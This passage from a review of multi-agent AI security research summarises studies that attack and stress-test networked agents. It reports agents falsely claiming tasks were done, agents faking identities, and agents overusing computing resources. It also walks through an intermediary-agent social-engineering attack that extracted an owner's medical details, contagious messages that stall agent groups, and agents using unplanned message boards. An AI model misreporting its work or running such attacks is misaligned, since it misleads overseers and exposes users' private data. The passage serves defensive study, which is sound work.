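Another attack used an honest agent as an intermediary. The attacker told this agent that it was another agent's "onboarding buddy" and asked it to report back. The intermediary wrote its own friendly questions, and over five messages the target disclosed its owner's medical schedule and other personal details. Nothing in their conversation pointed to the attacker. Signing each message would not have exposed the attack, because the signatures would have correctly identified the intermediary as the sender. The network would have needed a record linking the intermediary's questions to the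 attacker's request. Microsoft Research suggests keeping such records, but again did not test whether they would have stopped the attack.

Resistance to attacks also spread between agents. One agent wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post, and other agents later used similar language when they refused attacks that had worked before. New agents adopted the same norms before encountering any of the attacks. This suggests that the post helped, but the researchers had no comparison group of agents that never saw it.

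All of this happened on one platform, and the relay test involved only six agents. Microsoft Research doesn't report how often each attack failed or how many agents received the messages about the audit. The tests show that such failures can happen to agents on a running network, but not how often to expect them.

### Loops and unsafe habits in a smaller laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and gave them email, persistent memory and access to a private chat service. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

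One of the failures happened without an attacker. An agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. The researchers eventually fixed this by restricting it to unread messages. A rule like this stops spam before it is sent, while still letting the agent send new information.

Shapira and colleagues also report that agents said they had completed tasks when the state of the computer contradicted this. These agents may not have been lying, since they may not have checked. But another agent that relies on such a report will be misled either way, so it is safer to check the result directly. Other failures included faked identities, excessive use of computing resources, and unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another.

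People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used their timers to work independently. The setup also went against OpenClaw's security advice not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent's communication channels. Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out which failures were possible and did not try to estimate how common they are.

*CORBA* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds experimental evidence that a contagious message can stall an entire group of language-model agents. The attack spread through groups connected in different ways and kept their agents busy with pointless work. Its messages often looked harmless, so they are hard to catch by reading each one separately. Limiting repeated forwarding would not require recognising the content, but it could also block a genuine warning that many agents should receive.

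Such limits and records cover only the channels an operator knows about. In several cases in 2026, agents found shared message boards that nobody had planned for them to use.
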